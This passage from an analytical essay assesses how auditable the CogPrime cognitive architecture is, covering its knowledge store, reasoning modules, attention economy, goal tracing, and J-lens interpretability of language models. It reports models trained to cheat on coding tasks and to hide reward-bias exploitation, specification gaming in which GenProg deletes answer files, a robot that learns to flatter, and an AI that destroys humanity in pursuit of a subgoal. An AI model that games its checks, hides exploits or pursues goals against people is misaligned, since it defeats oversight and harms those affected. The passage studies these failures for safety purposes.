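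The size of the store is a more basic problem. At ten seconds each, a million Atoms would take one person about 2,800 hours to read, or 70 working weeks, and the system would keep changing during that time. Whether people can follow thousands of connected rules has to be tested, so anyone whose safety case relies on human readers should measure how well they do. One way is to plant errors. Suppose an engineer hides twenty false statements in the store, and the readers find twelve of them along with thirty genuine errors. Their detection rate is 60%, which suggests that there are about fifty genuine errors in total and that twenty are still undiscovered. This assumes that genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They are probably harder, because an engineer can only plant errors that someone has thought of.

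### The cat that comes back

Someone who could read each Atom perfectly would still miss much of the system's knowledge, because CogPrime stores concepts in two forms, which also lets it rebuild a deleted one. Goertzel calls this memory "glocal", meaning both global and local. In his "cat" example, the concept's explicit core is the "key" and the wide pattern of weak associations is the "map". Activating the key usually activates the map, and activating enough of the map activates the rest, including the key.

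A rebuilt key may differ slightly from the original. Goertzel presents the rebuilding as a strength, and it would be one for a robot with a damaged memory, but it is a problem for an engineer who wants to remove something.

Suppose the key for "cat" includes the statement that cats scratch people who pull their tails, with a strength of 0.8, and an engineer deletes it. The system still stores memories of forty occasions when someone pulled a cat's tail, and the cat scratched them in thirty. By counting these, the system can recreate the statement with a strength of 0.75. A search for the original Atom would find nothing, even though a slightly different Atom, with another name or no name, now served the same function.

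The design can recover lost knowledge in several ways. PLN can derive a deleted conclusion again from its premises. Concept creation can turn a map back into a key, since it stores the patterns it finds as new Atoms. Procedures can also be recovered, as in another of Goertzel's examples, where an agent that has partly forgotten how to build the base of a tower works it out again from what it knows about building the middle.

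The engineer could try to delete the map as well, but it consists of fragments of other items, so removing every weak association that contributes to "cat" would also damage what the system knows about dogs, fur and milk. A filter could block new Atoms that resemble the deleted one, but it might not recognise an unlabelled version with small changes. So the absence of an Atom is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The engineer needs to let the system run for a while, put it in situations where the knowledge would matter, and see what it does. Nobody has tried this on a complete CogPrime, so we don't know how quickly deleted knowledge would return.

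Maps also limit what an inspector can learn from a rule that is still there, because much of the rule's meaning lies in the activity that ECAN sets off around it. Two virtual dogs could have the same rule, that asking Bob for food leads to getting food, with the same truth value. In one dog, activating the rule might bring up memories of Bob sharing his toys, and in the other, memories of him losing his temper. The first dog would probably ask Bob, while the second might look for someone else. To tell the dogs apart, the inspector would need a recording of which Atoms gained importance after the rule became active.

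Goertzel thinks logical reasoning works best on the key, while attention and the choice of which inferences to try work best on the map. So the explicit statements show what PLN could conclude, but the weak associations strongly influence which of those conclusions it reaches.

### Reading a neural network in 2026

When Goertzel described CogPrime in 2012, explicit storage had an obvious advantage over the unlabelled numbers in a neural network, but that advantage has since shrunk. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to, much as CogPrime's processes share the AtomSpace.

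Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a way to attach words to some of these numbers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change in the numbers at one layer would change the numbers at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

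*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and token *t*. To read a particular state *h*, they multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and then apply *W*, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final numbers into scores for words:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*))

The highest-scoring words form a short list of those the state tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging filters out effects specific to one prompt.

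In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. In another experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they swapped the Soccer component for Rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

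This kind of swap is a good reply to McDermott. The researchers choose the word based on how the numbers affect the model's output, then change the numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the word would lead them to expect. A CogPrime analyst could run the same test on a labelled Atom.

Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The part that the lens could express in words (the "J-space" component) made up a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but it had much more influence on what the model reported. Swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder.

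This looks much like a key and a map, and there was some sign of reconstruction. In the swap experiment, the remainder's small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed at every layer and token, so the effect seems to have come from the model writing the concept back into its readable part. The researchers had to block the concept continuously to keep it out, and a single deletion from an AtomSpace may fail for the same reason.

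For safety, the most interesting results come from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it was asked for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the lens at the start of its reply showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model's showed words such as "code" and "request". Another had learned to exploit biases in the systems that graded it and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated prompts, but never in the comparison model's. The researchers knew what was wrong with each model and chose which words to count accordingly, which an analyst couldn't do with an unfamiliar model.

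The J-lens has other limits. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and some of its readouts make no sense to people. It also misses much of what a model does automatically. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it answered "French" when asked about the language but continued the passage in Spanish. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough, because a harmful habit might become automatic in the same way.

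Outside experts broadly agree. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses but also to produce many false positives and miss important things. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important. Anthropic invited the commentary, but Nanda works for a competitor and ran his own replication, which makes his support somewhat more credible.

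### Which questions each system can answer

An AtomSpace is still much easier to read than a language model when an inspector wants to know exactly what the system has stored. It distinguishes cats eating mice from mice eating cats, attaches a truth value to each statement, and can record the premises behind it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. An inspector can also search an AtomSpace for every explicit rule of a given form and get a definite answer, which nobody can do with a language model.

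An inspector may now find it easier to see what a language model is working on at a given moment than what CogPrime is working on. In CogPrime, the inspector could sort the Atoms by short-term importance and get an exact list, but most of the entries would have no name. The J-lens gives an approximate list, but its entries are words and word fragments. The list takes little compute to produce, and researchers have tested the J-lens on models that people use, while the comparable claims about CogPrime concern a system that nobody has finished.

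The choice between the two isn't always clear-cut because, according to OpenCog, the AtomSpace can also hold large, sparse vectors similar to those in neural networks. An inspector could find such a vector with a query but would need other methods to interpret it.

Neither kind of reading can show that a system has forgotten something or contains nothing dangerous. The danger might be in an AtomSpace's unlabelled Atoms or weak associations, or in the more than 90% of a language model's activity that the J-lens doesn't put into words.

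## Checking the reasoning, learning and attention modules one at a time

An analyst who finds the statement "older men in ties tend not to come back" in an AtomSpace knows what the system has stored, but not whether the module that wrote it works properly. To find out, the analyst has to specify what the module is supposed to do, then test or prove that it does so.

Checking modules one at a time is awkward for PLN and ECAN, which are too entangled with the goal system and concept creation to count as separate modules in a running CogPrime. But an analyst can still take each one out, give it fixed inputs and check its arithmetic. MOSES is easier to check because people already use it by itself. In every case, the result covers only the inputs the analyst chose, whereas in the full system other processes would supply the inputs.

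### PLN's deduction rule

Goertzel says that PLN's mathematics should produce conclusions from uncertain premises, with fairly accurate estimates of how uncertain those conclusions are. So the analyst has to check a conclusion's confidence as well as its strength.

The deduction rule is a good place to start. Given how many A's are B's and how many B's are C's, it estimates how many A's are C's:

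*s*(AC) = *s*(AB) · *s*(BC) + (1 − *s*(AB)) · (*s*(C) − *s*(B) · *s*(BC)) / (1 − *s*(B))

Here *s*(AB) is the share of A's that are B's, and *s*(B) is the share of all cases that are B's.

Suppose the robot's preschool has had 1,000 visitors. Half of them live nearby (B), and 60% came back after their first visit (C). Among those who live nearby, 90% came back. The robot wants to know how many of the visitors who wear ties (A) came back, and it knows that 80% of them live nearby. PLN would calculate:

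0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

The 0.72 comes from tie-wearers who live nearby, and the 0.06 from those who live further away. The robot has no return rate for distant visitors, but the formula gives one. Of the 600 people who came back, 450 live nearby, so the other 150 are from the 500 distant visitors, a rate of 30%.

All this assumes that ties make no difference once we know where a visitor lives. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and the premises don't support it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 visitors (5%) wear ties, 40 from nearby and ten from further away. PLN estimates that 39 of them came back. But the 50 nearby visitors who never came back could include all 40 nearby tie-wearers, and the 350 distant visitors who never came back could include the other ten. Then nobody in a tie came back, as we would expect if they were all school inspectors.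 It's also possible that all 50 came back. The premises are exactly right in both cases, so the true proportion of tie-wearers who came back can be anything from 0 to 1.

The range is narrower when A is common. If 500 visitors wear ties, 400 of them live nearby. At most 50 of those 400 didn't come back, so at least 350 of the 500 tie-wearers did, and the true value lies between 0.7 and 1. This calculation takes very little compute, so a developer could have PLN store the range beside every deduced link. A wide range would mean that the conclusion depended mostly on the independence assumption, though it could still be right.

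### Why more evidence may not help

In its simplest form, PLN's confidence value is

*c* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of observations and *k* is a constant that the developers choose. With *k* = 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5, ninety give 0.9, and 990 give 0.99.

That is sensible for a link the system has observed directly. It works much less well for deduced links, because counting more visitors makes the premises more certain but doesn't test whether ties matter. If an implementation gives a conclusion the confidence of its least certain premise, PLN could assign the figure of 0.78 a confidence of 0.99 even though no tie-wearer has ever come back.

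Goertzel's fuller version uses indefinite probabilities, which replace the single strength with an interval, a credibility level and a number of future observations. For example, if a statement has the interval 0.7 to 0.9, a credibility of 95% and 20 future observations, the system's estimate should still lie in that interval with 95% probability after 20 more observations. To make a deduction, PLN draws many sets of plausible values for the premises, applies the formula to each set, and takes an interval from the results.

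Indefinite probabilities handle uncertain premises quite well. If the share of tie-wearers who live nearby could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the conclusion ranges from 0.72 to 0.84. But every sampled value goes through the same formula, which assumes independence, so the interval doesn't account for errors from that assumption. As the robot learns more about where its visitors live, the interval narrows around 0.78, even if the right answer is 0.

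Direct evidence about tie-wearers would correct the mistake if PLN gave it enough weight. PLN can merge two estimates by averaging them in proportion to the evidence behind each. Suppose the robot watches ten visitors in ties and none comes back, but the deduced estimate of 0.78 counts for as much as forty observations. The merged value is (40 × 0.78 + 10 × 0) / 50, or about 0.62. If the deduction counted for only two observations, the merged value would be 0.13. An overconfident deduction therefore takes more evidence to correct. The averaging is also valid only if the two estimates rest on separate evidence, and two modules may have counted the same observations.

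### Testing PLN

Some of PLN's behaviour can be proved. When the premises are consistent, the deduction formula is a weighted average of two return rates, so its result always lies between 0 and 1. That guarantee can fail when the premises are inconsistent. If the store contained a figure of only 40% for visitors who came back, while its other figures implied that 45% were nearby visitors who came back, the formula would give distant visitors a return rate of −10%. Such contradictions are likely when several processes revise different numbers at different times, so the code has to catch them. It also has to handle an *s*(B) of 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

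The analyst can test PLN's estimates by collecting conclusions with a strength of about 0.78 and counting how many are true. Out of 400 unrelated conclusions, about 312 should be true, and a well-calibrated reasoner would land between 296 and 328 about 95% of the time. If only 250 are true, the reasoner is poorly calibrated. The analyst should repeat the test for different topics and for long and short chains of reasoning, because PLN could be right on average but consistently wrong about a particular topic or length of chain.

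Conclusions that PLN never reaches are harder to find. Given a question, PLN lists combinations of inference rules and stored knowledge that might answer it, and estimates each one's chance of success from similar past inferences. It then pursues the promising combinations in the same way. If none looks promising, PLN is stuck and another process should take over. An unusual problem might therefore get no answer even though PLN has all the necessary premises. The analyst can pose problems with known answers and measure how often this happens, but a good result on ordinary problems is weak evidence about unusual ones, for which past inferences are a poor guide.

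### MOSES and the score

MOSES promises to find a small program with a high score. The score comes from a fitness function, a formula that rates how well each candidate does on the task. The search runs roughly as follows:

1. MOSES takes a starting program, which may be trivial, and puts it into standard form.
2. It identifies "knobs", places where the program could change. In "older and wears a tie", one knob might negate "older", and another might replace "tie" with "hat".
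3. It tries many combinations of knob settings and scores the resulting programs. Ten knobs with three settings each give 59,049 possible programs.
4. It adds the best ones to a pool and discards programs that are clearly worse than others already there.
5. It picks a program from the pool as the next starting point, and repeats the process until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

Only the score tells this loop what the developer wanted. Suppose the developer wants a rule that predicts which visitors will come back, and 95 of the 100 visitors in the training data did. The score is the number of correct predictions minus half a point for each symbol in the program. A program with nine symbols gets 98 visitors right and scores 93.5. A program with one symbol, which always answers "yes", gets 95 right and scores 94.5. So MOSES should select the one-symbol program, even though it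 can't identify any visitor who won't return, and MOSES would be working correctly as a maximizer of the score.

Other evolutionary systems have produced stranger results. Researchers used GenProg, which repairs faulty software, on a program that sometimes sorted lists incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and printed nothing, so there was no difference to find. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move fast, and some grew tall and fell over, because falling counted as movement.

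None of these cases involved MOSES, but they depended on a gap between what the score measured and what the developers intended, which also exists in MOSES. They also show why a high score can be a warning sign, so a developer who sees a perfect score appear suddenly should read the program before treating it as a success.

Even with a good fitness function, MOSES's training results are weaker evidence than they look. The rule that *n* clean trials limit the failure rate to about 3/*n* applies to a program chosen before the trials, but MOSES chooses a program because it did well in them. If a million candidates each fail 1% of the time, each has a 0.99^1000 (about 0.004%) chance of getting through 1,000 training cases without a failure, so we should expect about 43 to do so. A perfect record on those cases therefore wouldn't show that a program was better than the rest. The simplest solution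 is to hold back some cases until the search has finished. If the winner then handles 300 fresh cases without a failure, the 3/*n* rule applies again.

An analyst can check a small program on every possible input instead of a sample. A program that depends on ten yes-or-no facts, for example, has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can check its output for each one. The result holds regardless of how MOSES found the program, so nobody has to verify the search. This seems to me the most promising way to use formal checking in CogPrime, but it works only for programs with a manageable number of inputs, and somebody still has to specify the right outputs.

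### ECAN and its budget

ECAN allocates the system's processing and memory. An Atom with high short-term importance enters the attentional focus, the small part of the store that gets most of the processing. When memory runs short, the system may delete Atoms with low long-term importance.

The system gives Atoms currency when they prove useful and charges them rent for the resources they occupy. Currency also spreads to related Atoms, mainly along HebbianLinks, which record what tends to occur together. In Goertzel's examples, a HebbianLink connects "happy" with "smiling", and an inverse HebbianLink connects "dead" with "breathing", which rarely occur together.

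It is easy to prove that passing currency around leaves the total unchanged. Suppose every Atom gives away a fraction *d* of its balance in each round, and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the share of Atom *i*'s gift that goes to Atom *j*. Then the new balance of Atom *j* is

*x′*(*j*) = (1 − *d*) · *x*(*j*) + *d* · Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*i*)

with the sum taken over all Atoms *i*. Each Atom's shares add up to 1, so everything that leaves one balance arrives in another, and adding up all the new balances gives the old total. If a central bank pays the wages and collects the rents, the Atoms and the bank together always hold the same amount.

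This rules out runaway growth in the total, but the proof depends on two details in the code. If balances can go negative, a fixed total of 1,000 doesn't stop one Atom from holding a million while others have large negative balances. And if two processes update the same balance at once, one may overwrite the other's payment, and the currency in that payment disappears. An analyst can catch both problems by adding up the balances after every round and recording the largest and smallest.

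Nobody can prove in the same way that the relevant fact will get attention, and it can get too little even when ECAN's accounts balance. Suppose the robot is building a tower of blocks, and the store contains the fact that tall, thin things fall over. Every Atom passes on 20% of its balance per round. The goal system keeps the "tower" Atom at 400 units, so it passes on 80. Its strongest associations are with "beautiful" and "teacher", and only 5% of the 80 units go to the fact about falling. That Atom receives four units per round but also passes on 20% of what it has, so its balance levels off at 20. If an Atom needs 30 units to enter the attentional focus, PLN may never consider the fact that could keep the tower from falling.

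The analyst can prove the more limited claim that a sufficiently strong link from a sufficiently important Atom will bring a fact into focus within a stated time. In this example, if the fact about falling received 8% of the currency from "tower", its balance would be certain to pass 30. Starting from zero, that would take 13 rounds, and the tower might have fallen by then. Proving that this happens for every relevant fact would require knowing in advance which facts are relevant, and that knowledge would make ECAN unnecessary.

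The analyst has to test relevance by experiment. One way is to set problems that the system can solve only with a particular fact, then record whether the fact enters the focus in time. When the system fails, the analyst can raise the fact's importance by hand and run the problem again. If the system now succeeds, the fault was in ECAN. If it fails again, the problem is in the reasoning or the fact itself. Without this second run, an ECAN failure is easy to mistake for a PLN failure, because either could lead a robot to build a tower that falls over even though it has stored the fact that towers can fall.

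Goertzel accepts that other methods might allocate attention more accurately but would need more computing power. Giving up some accuracy to save computing power is reasonable for most purposes. But developers could have the system check a handful of safety warnings before every action, so that those warnings do not rely on ECAN.

### Model checking belief-desire-intention agents

Researchers have applied formal verification to agents that resemble parts of CogPrime but are much smaller. Most used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and reports a route to any state that violates a stated property.

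Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) checked belief-desire-intention agents in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. These agents have explicit beliefs, long-term goals (desires) and goals they are currently pursuing (intentions), and they choose from plans written by programmers. The checker ran the agent's actual code and explored every combination of the sensor reports and messages that the team allowed.

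They made the problem manageable by proving things about the agent's beliefs and choices rather than about the world. They showed that a car accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car in front is safe, not that it never gets too close. They relied on other researchers' proof about what distance is safe.

A simulated rescue robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person shows how the two kinds of claim fit together. The team proved that if the robot never believes it has seen anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To conclude that it will actually find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. I think the most useful feature of the method is that it states these assumptions openly, so anyone can question them, for example by pointing out that people trapped in rubble sometimes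 move.

The team also checked satellite control software that had already been developed and tested in other work. In those tests, a "gremlin" program introduced hardware failures, and people physically pushed test satellites off course. Model checking still found cases that the code didn't handle. In one, a satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received a report of a newly broken thruster. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The team added plans to cover these cases. According to Dennis, errors of this kind typically involve priorities when several things happen at once. Dennis gives the example of a robot that has one rule for stopping at obstacles and another for following paths, and meets an obstacle on a path.

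The satellite results give an idea of the scale:

| What the team checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position, no faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite reaches its position, one thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| One satellite reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| A coordinating program arranges four satellites in a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
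| The coordinating program changes the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The times are for a laptop of the period, so a modern machine would be faster. But the team had to weaken the property for three thrusters, because the stronger version would have taken too long to check. They also left thruster failures out of the runs with several satellites, and didn't consider corrupted messages or messages from unknown agents. Dennis and colleagues call their checker's slowness their most urgent problem. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) still describes the same framework.

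An analyst could use this method on a version of CogPrime with frozen rules and a short list of possible beliefs. The proof would then show that the system acts properly on its beliefs, but a separate test of PLN would have to show that those beliefs are reasonable. For example, a robot that never builds anything it believes to be unstable can still build an unstable tower if PLN has misjudged the tower's stability.

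### Soar copilots and forgetful ACT-R models

The work on Soar comes closer to checking an existing cognitive architecture. In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues (2018) automatically translated a Soar copilot into the language of the model checker Uppaal. The copilot had 15 rules and handled engine failure during take-off. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) went further with a copilot that assisted the pilot of an air taxi when a position sensor became unreliable or a damaged vehicle blocked the landing pad. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center advised them.

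A translator turned each Soar rule into a condition and a resulting change for another checker, nuXmv. The team ran 24 queries for the sensor problem and 26 for the blocked landing pad. The longest took 140 steps of execution. One property required the copilot to keep using the same sensor until that sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees to switch.

The team found nine errors over the whole project. One rule covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. Random testing could easily miss this error. In another case, the copilot could recommend switching sensors without checking whether the new one was reliable.

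Two of the nine errors were in the translation. In one, the translator gave some variables the wrong type, and the checker then "proved" properties that should have failed. This is a good reason to test a checker on a false property before trusting it with anything important. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) is more rigorous. It defines mathematically what an ACT-R model does, translates that definition into a logic-based programming language, and proves the translation sound and complete. The proof covers an abstract version of ACT-R, so a programmer could still introduce mistakes when implementing it.

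The copilot proofs also depended on a model of the aircraft. Without it, the checker produced situations such as full throttle with no gain in height, which the team could reasonably exclude. The checker also produced a case where a sensor failed and recovered before the copilot diagnosed the fault. That seems quite possible in a real aircraft, so I would want a separate test for it.

The team left several other cases for later, including a pilot who is too busy to answer and a copilot that learns. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the team later let the copilot learn how early a pilot wants a sensor warning, and proved each requirement again for the resulting system. This learning is narrow, since it adjusts one preference and doesn't change the modules.

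Psychologists use ACT-R models to test theories about how people think, and researchers have checked these models because a programming error could make a good theory look bad. The 2018 paper *But does it really do that?* points out that running a model repeatedly may never reveal such errors, such as a situation in which no rule applies and the model stops.

*On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* (Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski, 2019) represents every rule and every remembered fact as a small state machine with a clock. A model checker can look for places where the model gets stuck, facts it should never form, and tasks it can't finish as quickly as people do. The analyst has to set a maximum number of facts in advance, although the checker can detect when the limit is too low. The paper tests the method on artificial models and one from the research literature, and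 reports that it scaled well as facts and rules were added.

However, Langenfeld and colleagues assumed perfect memory. In ordinary ACT-R, a rarely used fact may have too little activation for the model to retrieve it. They left activation for future work, reasoning that errors which occur with perfect memory would still occur with imperfect memory. That is true, but imperfect memory can also cause new errors. One of their example models adds numbers by counting, so to add two to three it has to retrieve the facts that four follows three and five follows four. If it can't retrieve the second fact, and has no rule for handling a failed retrieval, it gets stuck at four. A check that assumes perfect memory wouldn't find this error. The problem would be worse in CogPrime, where ECAN's importance values affect nearly every step of reasoning.

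## Tracing actions back to goals

PLN, MOSES and ECAN could all pass their separate checks and still work together towards the wrong goal. To find out which goal a robot's action serves, an analyst has to trace it back through the rule and subgoals behind it to a goal the designers put in.

CogPrime's design should help with tracing actions back to goals, because its goals are Atoms and ordinary logical links connect them to their subgoals. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel suggests the ubergoals of pleasing the teacher, learning new information and skills, and protecting the robot's body.

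### From an ubergoal to an action

One of the tasks that Goertzel proposes for a young system involves a person called Hugo. The robot has the goal of pleasing him, and it should learn that he tends to be happy when it tells him something it hasn't told him before. With made-up numbers, the steps from the goal to an action would be roughly these:

1. The designers supply the ubergoal "please Hugo".
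2. Hugo was happy on eight of the ten occasions when the robot told him something new. PLN therefore links "tell Hugo something new" to the ubergoal with a strength of 0.8, which makes it a subgoal.
3. The system finds a cognitive schematic for the subgoal. When Hugo is in the room and not talking (the context), describing the latest thing it has learned (the procedure) tells him something new (the goal) with a strength of 0.9.
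4. The ubergoal passes currency to the subgoal through what Goertzel calls requests for service. The subgoal in turn pays for procedures that seem likely to achieve it.
5. Action selection picks a well-funded procedure that suits the current context, and the robot tells Hugo about a beetle.

The chance that the beetle pleases Hugo is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, plus a little for the possibility that he is happy even though he has already heard about it.

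To trace this action, the analyst needs the truth values on the links, which show why the system expected the beetle to please Hugo, and the payments, which show why it pursued that goal at that moment. Both change constantly, so the analyst needs the figures from the moment of the decision. A link with a strength of 0.8 today may have had a strength of 0.4 when the robot acted.

A rule about one person may also rest on evidence about another. In one of Goertzel's virtual dog examples, Bob often responds well when the dog asks for food, and Jim has a lot in common with Bob, so the dog infers that Jim may respond well too. The inference is sensible, but an analyst who traces a rule about Jim may find that it rests entirely on what Bob did.

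A subgoal can look sinister until the analyst finds its parent goal. For example, if a robot needs help with a tower, Goertzel wants it to work out that Ben is more likely to agree when he is alone, and to wait until then. The subgoal "wait until Ben is alone" might alarm an analyst who saw only that, but it is ordinary tact if the parent goal is "get help with the tower". A robot could use the same subgoal to get Ben to agree to something the other teachers would forbid, so the analyst has to follow the links all the way up.

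Some actions don't lead back to any ubergoal, and the analyst still has to explain them. Goertzel and Pitt want explicit goals to govern a significant percentage of the system's activity, but they also allow spontaneous behaviour. They suggest checking whether this behaviour is likely to harm the system's other goals, though this check is only as reliable as the system's predictions. OpenCog can also have implicit goals, which exist only as habitual patterns of activity.

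### The case for better-than-human ethics

Goertzel doesn't think anyone can guarantee that an AGI will behave ethically, and he points out that nobody can guarantee this of people either. He therefore compares AGIs with humans, claiming that an AGI with commonsensically ethical goals and sound inference should reliably behave better than any human.

He gives two reasons. First, people have confused and conflicting motives, whereas CogPrime would mostly do whatever its knowledge suggests is most likely to achieve its goals. Second, CogPrime could learn what its goals mean. Its designers could state them in ordinary language, and compassionate, intelligent people could then bring it up in something like a school, where it would develop its own version of common-sense ethics.

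The first reason works only if the goals are right. A person with a bad plan may get bored or embarrassed and give up, but a machine that pursues its goals consistently will also pursue a badly specified goal consistently. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second reason, which nobody has tested. Goertzel says his team had not developed any CogPrime system far enough for experiments on its ethics to mean much. They had tried out CogPrime's way of handling goals only in fairly simple virtual-world cases.

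Goertzel and Pitt go into more detail about the upbringing, and claim only that their nine proposals would improve the odds. Three of the proposals concern the machine itself:

- **Ethical knowledge in every kind of memory.** Episodic memory would let the system compare a situation with earlier ones, procedural memory would hold good habits, and attentional memory would help it notice that an ethical question had come up.
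- **Teaching through experience.** A system that hasn't yet learned to share isn't ready for lectures on justice. Its teachers should follow their own rules where it can see them, and explain why they praise or reproach it.
- **Stable top goals.** Each goal should belong to a network of related concepts, which gives it meaning and makes it harder to remove. One top goal should be to understand the others better, so that the system can balance conflicting goals instead of swinging between them.

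The other six concern the conditions in which the system is developed. Goertzel and Pitt want developers to keep early self-improvement slow and involve people in it (whether goals survive self-modification is a separate question). They also want developers to connect the system to the internet, where it can learn from many people, and to build online tools that help people with opposing values find common ground. They recommend creating a community of AGIs that could correct a member that goes wrong, and advancing ethical theory alongside the software. Finally, they want serious work to start early, while slower hardware and tools still limit the pace.

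Goertzel and Pitt are more cautious about explicit goals than the claim of superior ethics would suggest. They accept that a machine may not pursue the goals in its goal system, because other processes may push it in the opposite direction. Their virtual agents had much simpler goals, including demands for energy, certainty and the company of others. These came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's theory of motivation, and Goertzel and Pitt hadn't chosen them to promote friendliness.

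### A robot that learns to flatter

An invented example, much simpler than CogPrime's action selection, shows how a robot can have readable, reasonable goals and still do the wrong thing. The robot gives "please the teacher" a weight of 0.7 and "learn" a weight of 0.3. It can either build something new or repeat a compliment that has worked before. It scores each option by multiplying the chance of achieving each goal by that goal's weight and adding the results.

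| Action | Chance of pleasing the teacher | Chance of learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build something new | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Repeat the compliment | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.695 |

So the robot repeats the compliment. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem is the 0.95. Suppose the robot has paid the compliment 20 times and the teacher has smiled 19 times. The robot counts every smile as a success, so 0.95 is only the chance of a smile. The teacher may be smiling out of politeness while waiting for the robot to build something.

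Changing the weights would only hide this problem. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, building would beat flattery by 0.67 to about 0.65. But the robot would still treat polite smiles as success, and it would go back to flattery as soon as the blocks became a little harder to use.

CogPrime's published plans allow the same mistake. In the block-building scenario, the robot concludes that it has pleased the teacher because she calls its work beautiful. Goertzel and Pitt would start OpenCog's goal system with a bias towards seeking a teacher's approval. For ethical training in virtual worlds, they suggest giving more weight to feedback from people whom others accept socially, perhaps judged by how often others come back to talk to them. They admit that this is hard to measure. Charming flatterers would score very well, so the robot might learn ethics from them.

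### What "please the teacher" refers to

A readable label doesn't determine what a goal refers to. If an analyst follows McDermott's advice and renames "please the teacher" as "G7", the analyst is left with an Atom whose truth value rises when the teacher smiles or says something nice. "Make the teacher smile" would be an equally good name, because nothing in the robot's experience distinguishes the two. Stating the goal in English doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity, because the robot has to learn what the words mean from the same experience.

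The analyst can try to separate the two meanings with a test. Suppose the teacher smiles at the compliment and then, within the robot's hearing, tells a colleague that the compliments are getting tiresome. If the robot keeps giving compliments because it still expects a smile, "make the teacher smile" is the better name for its goal. If it stops, it may have been using the smile as a sign of something else, or it may just have learned to avoid complaints, so one test isn't enough.

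Explicit goals at least let a developer find and correct the mistake. An auditor could trace the 0.95 to 20 occasions and see that the only evidence of success was a smile. A developer could then have PLN treat the smile as evidence that the teacher is pleased, instead of treating it as the goal. Suppose a teacher who smiles at a compliment is really pleased half the time, while a teacher who praises a new structure is pleased nine times out of ten. If we ignore teachers who are pleased but don't show it, the chance of pleasing the teacher is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 for the compliment and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for building. The totals become about 0.36 and 0.62, so building scores much higher.

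PLN could easily do this calculation, but the "half" and the "nine out of ten" have to come from evidence other than smiles and praise. The developer could ask the teacher, though the teacher may be too polite to answer frankly.

The teaching that Goertzel and Pitt describe could supply more evidence. Their system would respond to other people's emotional states, compare the situation with remembered ones, and hear the teacher's reasons for praise or criticism. It would then have reason to doubt a compliment that produced a smile but no other sign of pleasure. This is an advantage over learning from a single reward, provided the signs are independent. If the system judges emotions mainly from faces, it will misread the smile twice and become more confident in the mistake.

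### When a subgoal displaces its parent

The flattering robot has a bad measure of its goal. A system can also have a good goal and undermine it while pursuing a subgoal, which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls a "subgoal stomp".

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone in the process.

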